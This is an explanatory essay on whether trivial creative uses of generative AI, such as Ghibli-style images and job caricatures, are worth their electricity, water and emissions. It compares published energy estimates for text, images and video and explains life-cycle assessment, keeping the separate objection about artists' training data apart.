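# Is a trivial creative use of AI worth its energy? Data-centre cost and training data as tests of everyday use

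## What does it mean to ask whether a meme is worth the electricity?

Generative AI systems make text, images, music and video from a short instruction, or prompt. They run in data centres, buildings full of servers that use electricity and often evaporate water to keep cool. Many people use these systems for amusement, and a common complaint is that this wastes electricity. Critics often add that the pictures depend on artists' work that AI companies took without asking. These are separate arguments that need different evidence.

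Both came up in the last week of March 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a new image generator. Within hours, according to GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*, users had flooded social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images*, described an entrepreneur in Germany who converted a photograph of his cat and considered hanging the result on the wall. Others restyled old memes. On 27 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "our GPUs are melting", referring to the chips that generate the images, and announced temporary limits on image requests. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT’s Studio Ghibli-style image generator proves AI isn’t sustainable* based its conclusion on this overload. But demand exceeding OpenAI's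 available chips is weak evidence of how much energy any one picture used.

Artists objected on other grounds. Karla Ortiz, who was suing other image-generator companies for copyright infringement, told O'Brien and Parvini that OpenAI was exploiting Ghibli's name and work to promote its products. Josh Weigensberg, a copyright lawyer, asked whether OpenAI had a licence to train on the films, and the company did not answer. OpenAI's tool refused requests for the style of a living artist but allowed "broader studio styles". Users also recirculated a remark by Hayao Miyazaki, Ghibli's co-founder, that AI animation was "an insult to life itself". He was responding in 2016 to a demonstration in which a writhing body dragged itself along by its head, and he had just spoken of a disabled friend. The remark is therefore poor evidence of what he would think of the cat, although he added that he would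 never want the technology in his own work.

Early in 2026, it became popular to ask ChatGPT for a caricature of oneself and one's job based on what it already knew, and this time the main complaint was about resources. The Sun Daily's *M’sian woman slams AI caricature trend, sparks debate over environmental impact* (2026) reported that a woman had blamed the pictures, in a viral post, for weather so hot that her drink melted within half an hour. She complained of wasted fresh water and told people to commission local artists instead. One commenter accepted AI for "something beneficial" but objected to "silly trends". Others replied that heavy internet use of any kind consumes resources. In The Spinoff's *There’s some scary stuff lurking beneath your funny AI caricatures* (2026), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, posed a question for each user: "Is the gain of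 this worth the cost" to the environment? By September the trend was portraits of oneself in 1980s denim, and Palat's *Can ChatGPT Prompts Fuel a Climate Crisis?* quoted one reply: "Well, there goes another glacier."

### One request, from phone to data centre and back

Some of the energy behind an AI-generated picture is used before anyone asks for it, when a company trains the model. Training is an enormous computation that adjusts the model until it captures patterns in a large body of data. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts the training of a recent leading language model at about 10^26 calculations. Training the final version of one such model, xAI's Grok 4, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Each answer the finished model produces is a separate and far smaller computation, called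 inference.

A user's prompt travels from the phone across the internet to a data centre, where software assigns it to a server. Most of the computing is done by accelerators, chips that carry out very many simple calculations at once, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). An ordinary processor and memory supply them with data. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture remains. Other machines sit idle in case traffic surges. All this equipment gives off heat. In modern centres, a liquid coolant carries the heat from the servers to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The finished picture goes back over the network to the phone.

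Electricity use is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. The effect on the climate is measured in CO2e, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as all the greenhouse gases emitted. Google's own study, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses both units. It found that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. Of that, the accelerators used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead 0.02 Wh.

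The emissions figure is based on the energy figure: at Google's 2024 average of 94 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 Wh produces 0.023 grams. It also includes 0.010 grams for making the hardware and for the company's direct emissions. Google's 94-gram average takes into account the clean power it buys. The grids where its data centres are located averaged 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, and using that average would raise the emissions from electricity to about 0.08 grams.

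Any such number depends on its system boundary, the list of things it counts. Elsworth and colleagues left out the phone, the outside network and the training of the model. Ostrovsky, who includes a share of development, arrives at about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. Water estimates vary far more. Google measured 0.26 millilitres of cooling water per prompt, about five drops. Tag (2026), in *Every Time You Asked ChatGPT to Draw You*, gave a figure about 2,000 times larger, 519 millilitres for a 100-word prompt, and traced it to a 2023 paper. Braddish, in *Caricature trend*, relayed a similar half-litre estimate for an older version of ChatGPT. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, the blogger and former physics teacher Masley includes the water that power plants use and still puts the total at only about 2 millilitres.

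These figures are all for text, and generating a picture uses more energy. Getting a picture also usually takes more than one request. *Towards Sustainable Creativity Support* (2025) points out that most generated images are intermediate steps towards an acceptable one, and *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) reports that the image generator Midjourney returns four images per prompt by default. An estimate therefore needs to state its functional unit, which is what the energy is measured per. The energy per image generated and the energy per picture kept can differ several times over.

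### Why the trivial case is hard for both sides

A creative use of AI is low-stakes when a person makes something for amusement or casual expression, such as a meme, a caricature or a joke clip, and little would be lost if it were never made. A designer's draft for a client does not meet this definition, even if the picture looks the same.

People who defend AI's energy demand usually point to more ambitious uses. Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* lists medical diagnosis, city planning and weather forecasting among the hoped-for gains, then raises the question of whether a "generative meme machine" deserves the same resources as a hurricane model. None of those gains can be credited to a caricature. Users who spoke to Saadi, in *What's with the AI caricatures taking over social media feeds?*, mostly mentioned curiosity about what ChatGPT knew of them. Albert Bifet, a professor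 of AI at the University of Waikato, told her that the picture feels personal and "a bit flattering", and that it starts conversations when friends react to it.

Critics have the opposite difficulty, because the emissions are so small. Masley adds up chip energy, idling, cooling, training, hardware manufacture and data transmission and gets 0.28 grams of CO2 for a ChatGPT text prompt. That is roughly nine times Google's figure for Gemini, but only about one part in 150,000 of an average American's daily emissions. Even if a picture emitted ten times as much as a text prompt and took ten attempts, the total would be under a thousandth of those daily emissions.

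### The complaint as an argument

Written out, the resource complaint has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The use has a real cost in energy, water or emissions.
2. That cost falls on people other than the user.
3. The benefit is small.
4. A cheaper alternative exists.
5. So the use is unjustified.

Measurement can show whether AI use imposes a burden and how large it is, but finding out who bears it means looking at particular places and household bills. In CP24's *The AI caricature trend has sinister risks, expert warns* (2026), privacy specialist Claudiu Popa said that data centres get water ahead of local residents, who bear the environmental harm. Ostrovsky cites a documented case in which nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed gas turbines beside a data centre. But xAI used that centre to train Grok 4, and the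 caricatures came from ChatGPT. A local harm counts against a particular picture only if it is connected to the service that made the picture. The evidence on household electricity prices is mixed, since several American states with many data centres saw smaller rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

The evidence for the benefit is what users say they got from the meme, together with some view about how much amusement is worth. The claim about alternatives depends on what the person would have done without the AI tool. The cartoonist Darren Blomfield told The Spinoff that he draws a caricature in about five minutes with paper and black ink. Masley, in *Why goofy AI art almost never seems wasteful to me*, compares an AI-made joke song and its cover, which he roughly estimates at 11 Wh, with five hours of work on a laptop, at 150 Wh. His comparison holds for someone who would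 otherwise have spent the five hours. Most people who posted a caricature would probably have posted nothing, which would have used less energy than either.

The conclusion follows only if we add a principle, roughly that nobody should impose a cost on others for a small benefit when a less costly alternative is available. The plausibility of this principle depends on what counts as a "real" cost. If any cost above zero counts, the first premise is plainly true, but the principle then condemns nearly every idle pleasure that uses electricity. If the cost has to be large enough to matter, the principle is easier to accept, but the premise is in doubt.

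*AI and the Water Wasting Machine* (Boyd, 2026) defends the stricter reading with a thought experiment about the Water Waster 3000, a product that uses drinking water to spin a wheel that drives nothing, though some people enjoy watching it. Boyd, a philosopher, expects people to judge that the machine wastes water whether it uses one gallon a day, a hundred or a thousand, and however much more other industries use. Masley holds that nobody should worry about even a useless prompt, just as no cook should use a dropper to remove a few unneeded millilitres of water from a pot. The two have different quantities in mind. Boyd's smallest machine uses a gallon a day, which at Google's rate is the cooling water for some 14,500 text prompts, so a firm intuition about the wheel may not apply to a few drops. Boyd grants that a chatbot is not the same as the wheel, and that disputes over the figures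 make it practically impossible to calculate value per millilitre.

The argument as written judges a single use of AI. Davis (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Sustainable?*, instead follows the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Henrik Skaug Sætra in calling for a structural analysis, which looks at AI as part of an economic and political system. Someone could accept that analysis, conclude that the industry is growing in a harmful way, and still find nothing wrong with making one caricature.

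### The second test

The provenance objection concerns where the training data came from and whether the people who made it consented or were paid. It holds that if a company built its model from people's work without permission, using the model is wrong because the user takes advantage of that or helps it continue. This argument does not depend on energy, so Ortiz's complaint about the Ghibli pictures would stand even if OpenAI ran entirely on solar power. Conversely, the Malaysian post recommended local artists as a better source of pictures but did not claim that OpenAI had wronged them.

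Meter readings are evidence about energy use but not about provenance, which has to be judged from court rulings, licences and records of what a company copied. Efficiency gains can also change the result of the energy test, but they cannot supply missing consent for the use of training data. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes Part 2*, responds to the resource argument by asking whether models become ethical once they are efficient enough. Bowman, who runs a university research lab, rejects both the resource and training-data arguments, for unrelated reasons. He argues that electricity does harm only if its source does, and he doubts that copyright as it now works deserves moral weight.

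The separation appears in survey responses. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) reports that 45 of 210 respondents raised ethical concerns. One wrote that the environmental and social impacts were not worth the little time the tools would save, and another that training AI "is basically theft". A tool could in principle pass both tests. *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (Marks, MacCormack and Li, 2026) describes work in progress on a tiny image generator that would use little power and learn only from data that was not scraped from the web.

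### How teachers put the question

Raicu's *The Environmental Impact of Generating Images with AI* (December 2024), a short case study from Santa Clara University in California, presents the resource test to students. It opens with a 2023 magazine headline that equated making one image with charging a phone. Raicu tells students that everyday use had by then overtaken training as a source of emissions, that people keep generating images until one satisfies them, and that free tools give them no reason to stop. She weighs this against the "playfulness and creativity" that users describe.

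Four discussion questions follow. Students identify everyone the tools affect, directly or indirectly, then evaluate the tools through six ethical "lenses": rights, justice, utilitarianism, the common good, virtue and care. The remaining questions ask who has a key role in responsible use and who should be responsible for educating the public about the environmental impact. There is no answer key. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Introduction to a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, which accompanies the lenses, warns that it is not an "ethics algorithm" and leaves the judgement to the user.

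The lenses separate the premises fairly well. A student can use the utilitarian lens to weigh the fun against the emissions, and the justice lens to consider who lives beside the data centre. The facts don't mention artists' consent, though a student could raise it under the rights lens. Raicu does not ask what the user would have done instead, so she leaves out the premise about alternatives. In her last question, she also assumes that the impact is large enough for the public to need educating about it, which a student with newer figures might dispute.

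In *Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* (2026), younger pupils used a footprint calculator and set limits on water, carbon and energy before debating which questions to an AI were worth the resources. When the system refused to answer one, a boy named Arjun called out, "Yo, we're wasting water for nothing!" This was close to Boyd's idea of waste, which is using resources and getting nothing in return. Another group capped water at 100 millilitres because that was "not that much". That allowance would cover more than 380 text prompts at Google's measured rate, but less than one at the half-litre rate in the press coverage of the caricatures.

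## How much electricity does one AI-made text, image or video take?

Published figures range from about 0.05 Wh for a short chatbot reply to more than 900 Wh for a five-second video, with most images between 0.1 and 4 Wh. Much of the difference is because some outputs need more computing than others. The rest is because researchers count different equipment or test models under conditions that a busy service wouldn't use.

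### Where the numbers come from

Anyone who can download a model can measure its electricity use by running it and reading the meters built into the hardware. Nvidia's GPUs report how much power they draw, and software adds up the readings while the model runs. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a chip that draws 700 watts for 36 seconds uses 7 Wh. One popular program, CodeCarbon, can also measure the CPU, and it estimates the memory's share by a rule of thumb. Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2026) used CodeCarbon for the GPU readings in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, but they caution that its estimates can differ from actual consumption, partly because it does not measure cooling or peripheral equipment.

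A company that runs its own service can meter the whole facility. Elsworth and colleagues listed every model behind Google's Gemini app, including the supporting ones that route and rank requests, and matched each to the machines that ran it. They measured the power drawn at those machines' power supplies, including when the machines were idle. Then they multiplied by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the power a data centre draws to the power its computers draw. Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, put Google's average PUE at 1.09, so cooling and power conversion add 9% to the power the computers draw.

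Outsiders can do neither for a commercial service, so they model it. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study that the journal *Joule* published in 2026, start from the speed of a server:

E = PUE × P × L ÷ (3.6 × TPS)

E is the energy of one reply in watt-hours, P is the server's power in kilowatts, and L is the length of the reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. TPS is the number of tokens the server produces per second for all its users combined, and dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. If a server draws 7 kilowatts and produces 2,000 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes up 0.15 seconds of its capacity and uses 0.29 watt-hours before overhead.

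Oviedo and colleagues ran this calculation 10,000 times per model, varying the reply length, power and overhead. For models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the median was 0.31 Wh, and half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

### A chatbot reply

The largest set of direct measurements comes from *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan study that tested 46 open models on seven tasks in 1,858 configurations. It counted only GPU energy. An ordinary chat reply averaged 184 joules (0.05 Wh). When models reasoned at length before answering graduate-level science questions, the average was 4,625 joules (1.28 Wh).

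Most of this 25-fold difference comes from length. The chat replies averaged 717 tokens and the reasoning replies 6,988. But each token of a long answer also takes more energy. A GPU draws some power whenever it is on, so operators process many requests together in a batch to spread that power use across them. Larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, but long answers fill up the chip's memory and leave room for fewer requests.

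One of the models, Qwen 3 32B, shows both effects. A single GPU could handle 512 chats at once but only 128 reasoning problems. Each token took 0.151 joules in chat and 0.312 joules in reasoning. At the average length for each task, a chat reply took 95 joules and a reasoned answer took about 2,200 on the same chip.

Batching also explains why some well-known estimates are so high. Elsworth and colleagues compare two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B that gave roughly 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt, a sixfold difference. The benchmark with the higher figure processes one request at a time, which makes models easy to compare but leaves the chip underused. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates made under such conditions overstate the energy use of a large service by 4 to 20 times. They also class a 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, which assumed no batching, as outdated. The Oviedo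 team all work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low numbers, but other groups' measurements mostly fall within the team's ranges. For Llama 3.1 405B, the team estimates 0.39 Wh, and the Michigan group's benchmark recorded 0.21 Wh for the GPUs alone.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from which equipment each study counts. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is almost five times Chung and colleagues' 0.05 Wh. But when Vahdat and Dean count only active chips, as many studies do, Google's figure drops to 0.10 Wh. This is lower than the accelerators' 0.14 Wh share of the full total, probably because the full method accounts for how heavily the chips are actually used in service. The remaining twofold difference could come from the models. Chung and colleagues' average includes small models, and each model is in its most energy-efficient configuration. Google doesn't disclose which model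 produced the median reply or how long the reply was.

The median of 0.31 Wh from Oviedo and colleagues covers a whole server and the building's overhead, but not the spare capacity that a service keeps ready. To estimate a large deployment's total demand, they multiply by 1.31 for uneven traffic, backup equipment and networking, which would bring the median to about 0.41 Wh. In a June 2025 blog post, Sam Altman gave a figure in the same range, 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, but he did not say what it included, so the agreement is weak evidence. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, similarly criticises company disclosures in general for using different boundaries, workloads and units.

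Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 Wh is higher because it includes a share of the energy used for development. An earlier estimate from the same organisation, Epoch AI, put a typical ChatGPT query at about 0.3 Wh without that share. This suggests that including development roughly doubles the figure, although the two estimates may not describe the same model. The size of the share is partly a matter of convention, because someone has to decide how much development computing to assign to each reply. According to Ostrovsky, AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on a final training run.

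### What a median leaves out

Google's figure is for the median prompt. In *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, Joshi argues that this can hide how much electricity the most demanding prompts use, since a minority of them could account for much of the total without changing the median. He points out that Google could have published the average and the range too, but did not. Google also left out images and video, although it can clearly measure their electricity use.

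Elsworth and colleagues defend using the median because the distribution is skewed. They argue that some prompts run to many tokens or go to models that few people use, and that these outliers vary so much over time that an average would misrepresent the typical user. They are right about the typical user, and the median is the better figure for someone who asks a chatbot for one funny caption.

Joshi's objection does hold for totals, though. Using Microsoft's simulation, Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each, which is more than twice their median. Without the factor of 1.31, the average is 0.56 Wh and the median 0.31 Wh. If one query in ten is a long reasoning task, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours and the average to 1.7 Wh, while the median would rise only slightly. Multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh by the number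 of Gemini prompts would therefore not give Google's consumption.

### An image

In a diffusion model, nearly all the work lies in removing noise. Iyengar and colleagues write the number of calculations for a picture made in T steps as:

total = reading the prompt + T × one denoising step + converting the result to pixels

Even with only ten steps, denoising accounts for more than 90% of the total. The researchers then fitted a power law, in which energy is proportional to the number of calculations raised to an exponent. For three large models, the exponent was between 0.97 and 0.99, so doubling the calculations nearly doubles the energy.

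Their readings for Qwen-Image, an open model with 20 billion parameters, show how far settings alone can move the result. All of them are for a single type of GPU making one image at a time:

- A picture of 256 by 256 pixels in ten steps took 0.051 Wh.
- Raising the number of steps to 50 brought it to 0.25 Wh.
- Turning on guidance, which runs each step with and without the prompt to keep the picture closer to the request, brought it to 0.49 Wh.
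- Enlarging the picture to 1024 by 1024 pixels brought it to 3.58 Wh.

That is a 70-fold increase within one model, but the image that used the least energy is little more than a rough thumbnail. At the full 1024 by 1024 pixels, the range narrows to 0.38–3.58 Wh. FLUX, another of the models, used seven to eight times as much energy at 32-bit numerical precision as at 16-bit.

*The Hidden Cost of an Image* (Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 open models on a desktop workstation with a high-end consumer graphics card, measuring the energy used by the GPU, processor and memory. Over more than 9,000 runs, the median energy per image ranged from 0.086 Wh for the most efficient model to 4.08 Wh for the least. Increasing the resolution from 512 by 512 to 1024 by 1024 pixels made no difference to the energy used by the PixArt models but multiplied that of the Lumina model by 4.75.

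Models that used more energy did not reliably produce better pictures. Lumina used the most and got the worst quality score, largely because it does badly at small picture sizes, while the model with the best score was among those that used less. Neither the subject nor the length of the prompt had a measurable effect on energy use, so a silly request uses as much electricity as a serious one if the model and settings are the same.

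In Chung and colleagues' tests, energy per image varied 20-fold between models. Model size was again a poor guide to energy use. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, mainly because it ran 50 steps instead of 28. At matched speeds, the median energy saving from using Nvidia's B200 chip instead of the older H100 was 35% for text, 15% for images and 4% for video.

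None of these studies measured the systems behind the Ghibli pictures or the caricatures. Bertazzini and colleagues excluded DALL·E and Midjourney because they could not run them on their own machine. MIT Technology Review asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for data in 2025. All three refused to share useful numbers, according to Willison, a software blogger who summarised the investigation. Google's disclosure that August covered only text.

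Iyengar and colleagues hope that their scaling law will predict how much energy closed models use. Applying it requires the model's size and number of steps, which the company may not disclose. Any energy figure for a ChatGPT picture based on this research is therefore an extrapolation from open models, and OpenAI's model may be much larger or work differently.

Many of those pictures also began with a photograph the user uploaded. Chung and colleagues found that adding images to a prompt raised the energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2 times, but they tested this on models that reply in text. The experiments on image generators started from written prompts, so they did not measure the energy used to restyle a photo.

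### One image, one phone charge

The phone-charge headline in Raicu's case study goes back to *Power Hungry Processing*, a 2023 preprint by Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell. The comparison applied to the least efficient image model they tested, Stable Diffusion XL, which used about 11.5 Wh per image. They took a full charge to be 12 Wh, the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate at the time. After the agency raised its estimate to 22 Wh, they changed the comparison to about half a charge. Scientific American's *AI Needs to Be More Energy-Efficient* uses the revised comparison, giving the upper limit as 50% of a charge.

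So the claim was roughly right for one model under one assumption about phones, but headlines applied it to AI images in general. Bertazzini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion XL again. None of their medians exceeded 4.08 Wh, so the model used at most about 36% of the 2023 figure, though their tests used different hardware and included some smaller images. Their 17 models used between 0.4% and 19% of a 22 Wh phone charge per image. MIT Technology Review's figure for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, as Willison reports it, was 2,282 joules (0.63 Wh), or about 3% of a charge.

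### A five-second video

Video models have to keep many frames consistent with one another, which makes them far more demanding. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out why for a popular open model, WAN2.1. The model divides a clip into tokens, each covering a small patch of the picture over a few frames. For T frames of H by W pixels, the number of tokens is:

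(1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16)

A clip at WAN2.1's default settings, 81 frames at 720 by 1280 pixels, comes to 76,500 tokens. At every denoising step, the model compares each token with all the others, so this part of the work grows with the square of the number of tokens. Doubling a clip's length nearly quadruples the energy it takes, and doubling both its height and width can multiply the energy by almost sixteen. Doubling the number of steps doubles the energy. Delavande and colleagues tested these predictions on an H100 chip and found average errors of about 12% for resolution, 7% for length and 2% for steps.

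The team then ran seven video models at their default settings. The smaller version of WAN2.1 took 410 seconds to make a clip of about five seconds. The chip used 79 Wh, close to the 80 Wh expected from running near its 700-watt maximum throughout, and the processor and memory brought the total to about 90 Wh. The larger version took 31 minutes and 415 Wh. LTX-Video made a clip of the same length, at lower resolution, in under ten seconds with 3.7 Wh. AnimateDiff used the least electricity, making a 1.6-second clip in four steps with 0.14 Wh, so a short looping joke can take less electricity than a single large still image. The team did not assess the clips' visual quality.

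Chung and colleagues' range for one video is 26 kilojoules to 1.16 megajoules, or about 7 to 322 Wh, for the GPUs alone. For the larger WAN2.1 model, their results imply about 80 Wh, while Delavande and colleagues recorded 360 Wh for the chip. Delavande and colleagues generated frames of 720 by 1280 pixels, which is 2.3 times as many pixels as Chung and colleagues' 480 by 832. If energy rises with the square of the pixel count, resolution alone would increase it 5.3-fold, which is enough to explain the 4.5-fold gap.

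The most quoted video figure is higher than any of these. Futurism's *High Voltage* repeats MIT Technology Review's finding that a version of CogVideoX used 3.4 million joules, or 944 Wh, to make a five-second clip at 16 frames per second. Delavande and colleagues measured only 25 Wh for an earlier version, but it made 49 frames of 480 by 720 pixels. The newer CogVideoX 1.5 works at 768 by 1360 by default, and five seconds at 16 frames per second is 80 frames. If MIT Technology Review's clip had that resolution, it contained about five times as many tokens and would have needed 5 to 25 times as much energy, or roughly 125 to 630 Wh.

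The way the energy was counted probably explains part of the remaining difference. Elsworth and colleagues note that the magazine doubled the Michigan group's chip readings to allow for cooling and other equipment. If it did the same for video, the chips used about 1.7 megajoules. That is still well above the 1.16 megajoules used by the most demanding model in the group's 2026 study, which also included CogVideoX 1.5. The 944 Wh clip is therefore better read as a high figure for one model in early 2025 than as the energy an AI video normally takes.

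### A joke image and a clip, worked through

The main figures cover different equipment, so the third column matters as much as the second.

| Output | Energy (Wh) | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply, average of open models | 0.05 | GPUs | Chung and colleagues |
| Reasoning reply, average of open models | 1.28 | GPUs | Chung and colleagues |
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Whole data centre | Elsworth and colleagues |
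| Typical query to a large model | 0.31 | Server and building overhead, modelled | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Message to a free chatbot | 0.6 | Includes a share of development | Ostrovsky |
| Image, 17 open models | 0.086–4.08 | GPU, processor and memory | Bertazzini and colleagues |
| Image, one model at different settings | 0.051–3.58 | GPU | Iyengar and colleagues |
| Video of about five seconds | 3.7–415 | GPU, processor and memory | Delavande and colleagues |
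| Video, default settings | 7–322 | GPUs | Chung and colleagues |

Suppose someone wants a picture of her boss as a medieval king, generates four versions and posts the best one. If she runs the most energy-efficient of the 17 open models on her own computer, the four versions take 4 × 0.086 = 0.34 Wh, with no data-centre overhead to add.

As a high estimate, four attempts on an online service running Qwen-Image at its most demanding settings would use 4 × 3.58 = 14.3 Wh at the chip. Doubling this to cover everything else in the data centre gives about 29 Wh for the picture she keeps. Doubling is crude but reasonable, since Google's full figure for text is 1.7 to 2.4 times its chip energy, depending on how one counts the chips. The estimate is probably too high for a busy service, because the measurement was for one image at a time. With the magazine's figure for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium,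 four attempts would use about 2.5 Wh.

One attempt at a five-second clip of the king falling off his throne takes 3.7 Wh with LTX-Video on a single machine. The larger WAN2.1 uses 360 Wh at the chip, or 720 Wh after doubling. If she makes four clips, as with the picture, the total is between 15 and 2,900 Wh.

Her choice of model can affect energy use more than the number of attempts. Four pictures from the most efficient of the 17 models use less than a tenth of the energy of one picture from the least efficient.

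## What does a full life-cycle estimate add to the electricity figure?

Besides the electricity used to generate a picture, a life-cycle estimate counts the making and scrapping of equipment, the user's phone or computer, the networks, and a share of the model's training. For Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, counting phones and networks raises the carbon per image by about 80%. A life-cycle estimate can also cover water and metals, which watt-hours track poorly. But the results depend heavily on accounting conventions. Two French assessments of work on the same type of chip differ by a factor of 2.7 in the carbon they assign to each hour of use.

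### The method

A life-cycle assessment (LCA) follows a product or service from raw materials to disposal. The international standards ISO 14040 and 14044 divide the work into four stages:

1. Goal and scope: the analysts decide what question to answer, what lies inside the system boundary and what the functional unit is.
2. Inventory: they list the electricity, equipment and materials that one functional unit requires.
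3. Impact assessment: they use databases to convert each item into environmental impacts, and add these up.
4. Interpretation: they check which conclusions hold, given the assumptions and gaps in the earlier stages.

Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, describe a carbon footprint as a simplified life-cycle assessment that covers only climate change. Assessments of AI often cover one or more of three other categories. Primary energy is all the energy taken from nature to supply the service, including what power stations lose as heat. Water consumption is water that evaporates or otherwise does not return to its source. Metal depletion is the use of scarce minerals, expressed as an equivalent mass of antimony, itself a scarce element. Under the factors in Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), extracting a kilogram of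 gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony, and extracting a kilogram of copper counts as less than a milligram.

In each category, the operational impact comes from running the equipment. The embodied impact comes from making it, transporting it and disposing of it.

### A year of Stable Diffusion

In *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* (2025), Berthelot and colleagues applied this method to a website that ran Stable Diffusion. Their functional unit was one year of service, from August 2022 to August 2023. They included the visitor's device, the networks, the web server, the GPUs that generated the images, the training of the model and data storage. They left out water because they had no reliable data and because the effect of water use depends on where and when it occurs.

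Repeating the whole training run to measure its electricity would have cost too much, so the team replayed a fraction of it. Training consists of hundreds of thousands of steps that each use about the same energy. The researchers ran some of these steps on one server with eight GPUs, similar to the original machines, using a set of captioned Pokémon pictures and an external power meter. For images of 512 by 512 pixels, their readings fitted a straight line:

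energy (kWh) = 0.00178 × number of steps + 0.0164

Version 1.5 of the model took 595,000 training steps, which gives about 1,060 kWh for one server and 33,900 kWh for all 32. The method works only when developers publish the number of steps and the hardware. The team also found that software meters, which many published figures for energy per image rely on, differed from the external meter by about 25% over a full training run.

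The website had 75 million visits. The researchers assumed that half of them led to one request, and each request returned four images, so the service made 150 million images. The year's total was 463 tonnes of CO2e, which can be divided in three ways:

- Per image: 463 million grams ÷ 150 million = 3.1 grams
- Per visit: 463 million grams ÷ 75 million = 6.2 grams
- Per request: 463 million grams ÷ 37.5 million = 12.3 grams

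A critic could quote this result as 463 tonnes, and a defender could quote the same result as 3.1 grams. For someone who makes one request and keeps the best of the four pictures, the relevant figure is 12.3 grams.

Even that figure depends on how the analysts treat visitors who request nothing. An earlier version of the study, Berthelot, Jay and colleagues' *Estimating the Environmental Impact of Generative-AI Services Using an LCA-Based Methodology*, calculated the footprint of a single use directly and got 7.84 grams for four images. The figures differ partly because dividing the yearly total by the number of requests adds a share of those visitors' browsing to each request. The later version also counted more of the training.

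### The user's own phone

Devices and networks account for 45% of the carbon in the Stable Diffusion assessment, over 30% of the primary energy and over 85% of the metal depletion. The data centre therefore accounts for about 1.7 of the 3.1 grams per image. An estimate that covers only the data centre leaves out the other 1.4 grams or so and most of the metal depletion, since phones and laptops contain batteries and screens that take a lot of scarce material to make.

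The 85% is probably too high, however. The researchers had no good data on GPU manufacturing and used a method designed for ordinary processors, which they say gives values that are too low. Mistral AI estimates the metal depletion of one text reply at 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent, without counting the user's device. The earlier Stable Diffusion study estimated only 0.067 milligrams for four images, with devices included.

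The user also could not have saved the 45% by choosing not to make the picture. Berthelot and colleagues carried out an attributional LCA, which divides existing impacts among the activities that share the equipment. They assigned each visit a share of the impact of manufacturing the phone, in proportion to the time spent on the site. But the user already owned the phone, and if she had spent that time scrolling through photographs, the same share would have gone to scrolling. Similarly, a fixed-line network uses much the same electricity whether or not one more picture crosses it. A consequential LCA, which estimates what changes as a result of a decision, would therefore give a smaller figure for devices and networks in this case.

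### Spreading training over uses

Training happens once and serves every later request. Kim and colleagues describe the usual way to share it out:

carbon per request = carbon from answering it + (carbon from training ÷ requests over the model's lifetime)

When a model is new, its total lifetime use is a guess. Berthelot and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the site's average monthly visitors by the number of months a version stays online. That period can be short. Version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion served the site for two months before version 1.5 replaced it.

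The later study gives figures for three training runs, those of versions 1.1, 1.4 and 1.5, which used about 61,700 kWh in total. Spread over 150 million images, that is 0.41 Wh each. If people had made only 1.5 million images, the share would be 41 Wh each, more than the high estimate of 29 Wh for a kept picture in the example of the medieval king. With 15 billion images, it would be 0.004 Wh. The training energy is the same in each case, so a smaller share does not mean that anyone saved electricity. Making another picture also does not increase the energy already spent on training.

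Mistral AI assessed its own language model, Mistral Large 2, with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, ADEME. Two other consultancies reviewed the results. The company estimates that training the model emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water and depleted resources equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony. A 400-token reply from its chatbot, Le Chat, adds 1.14 grams of CO2e and 45 millilitres of water.

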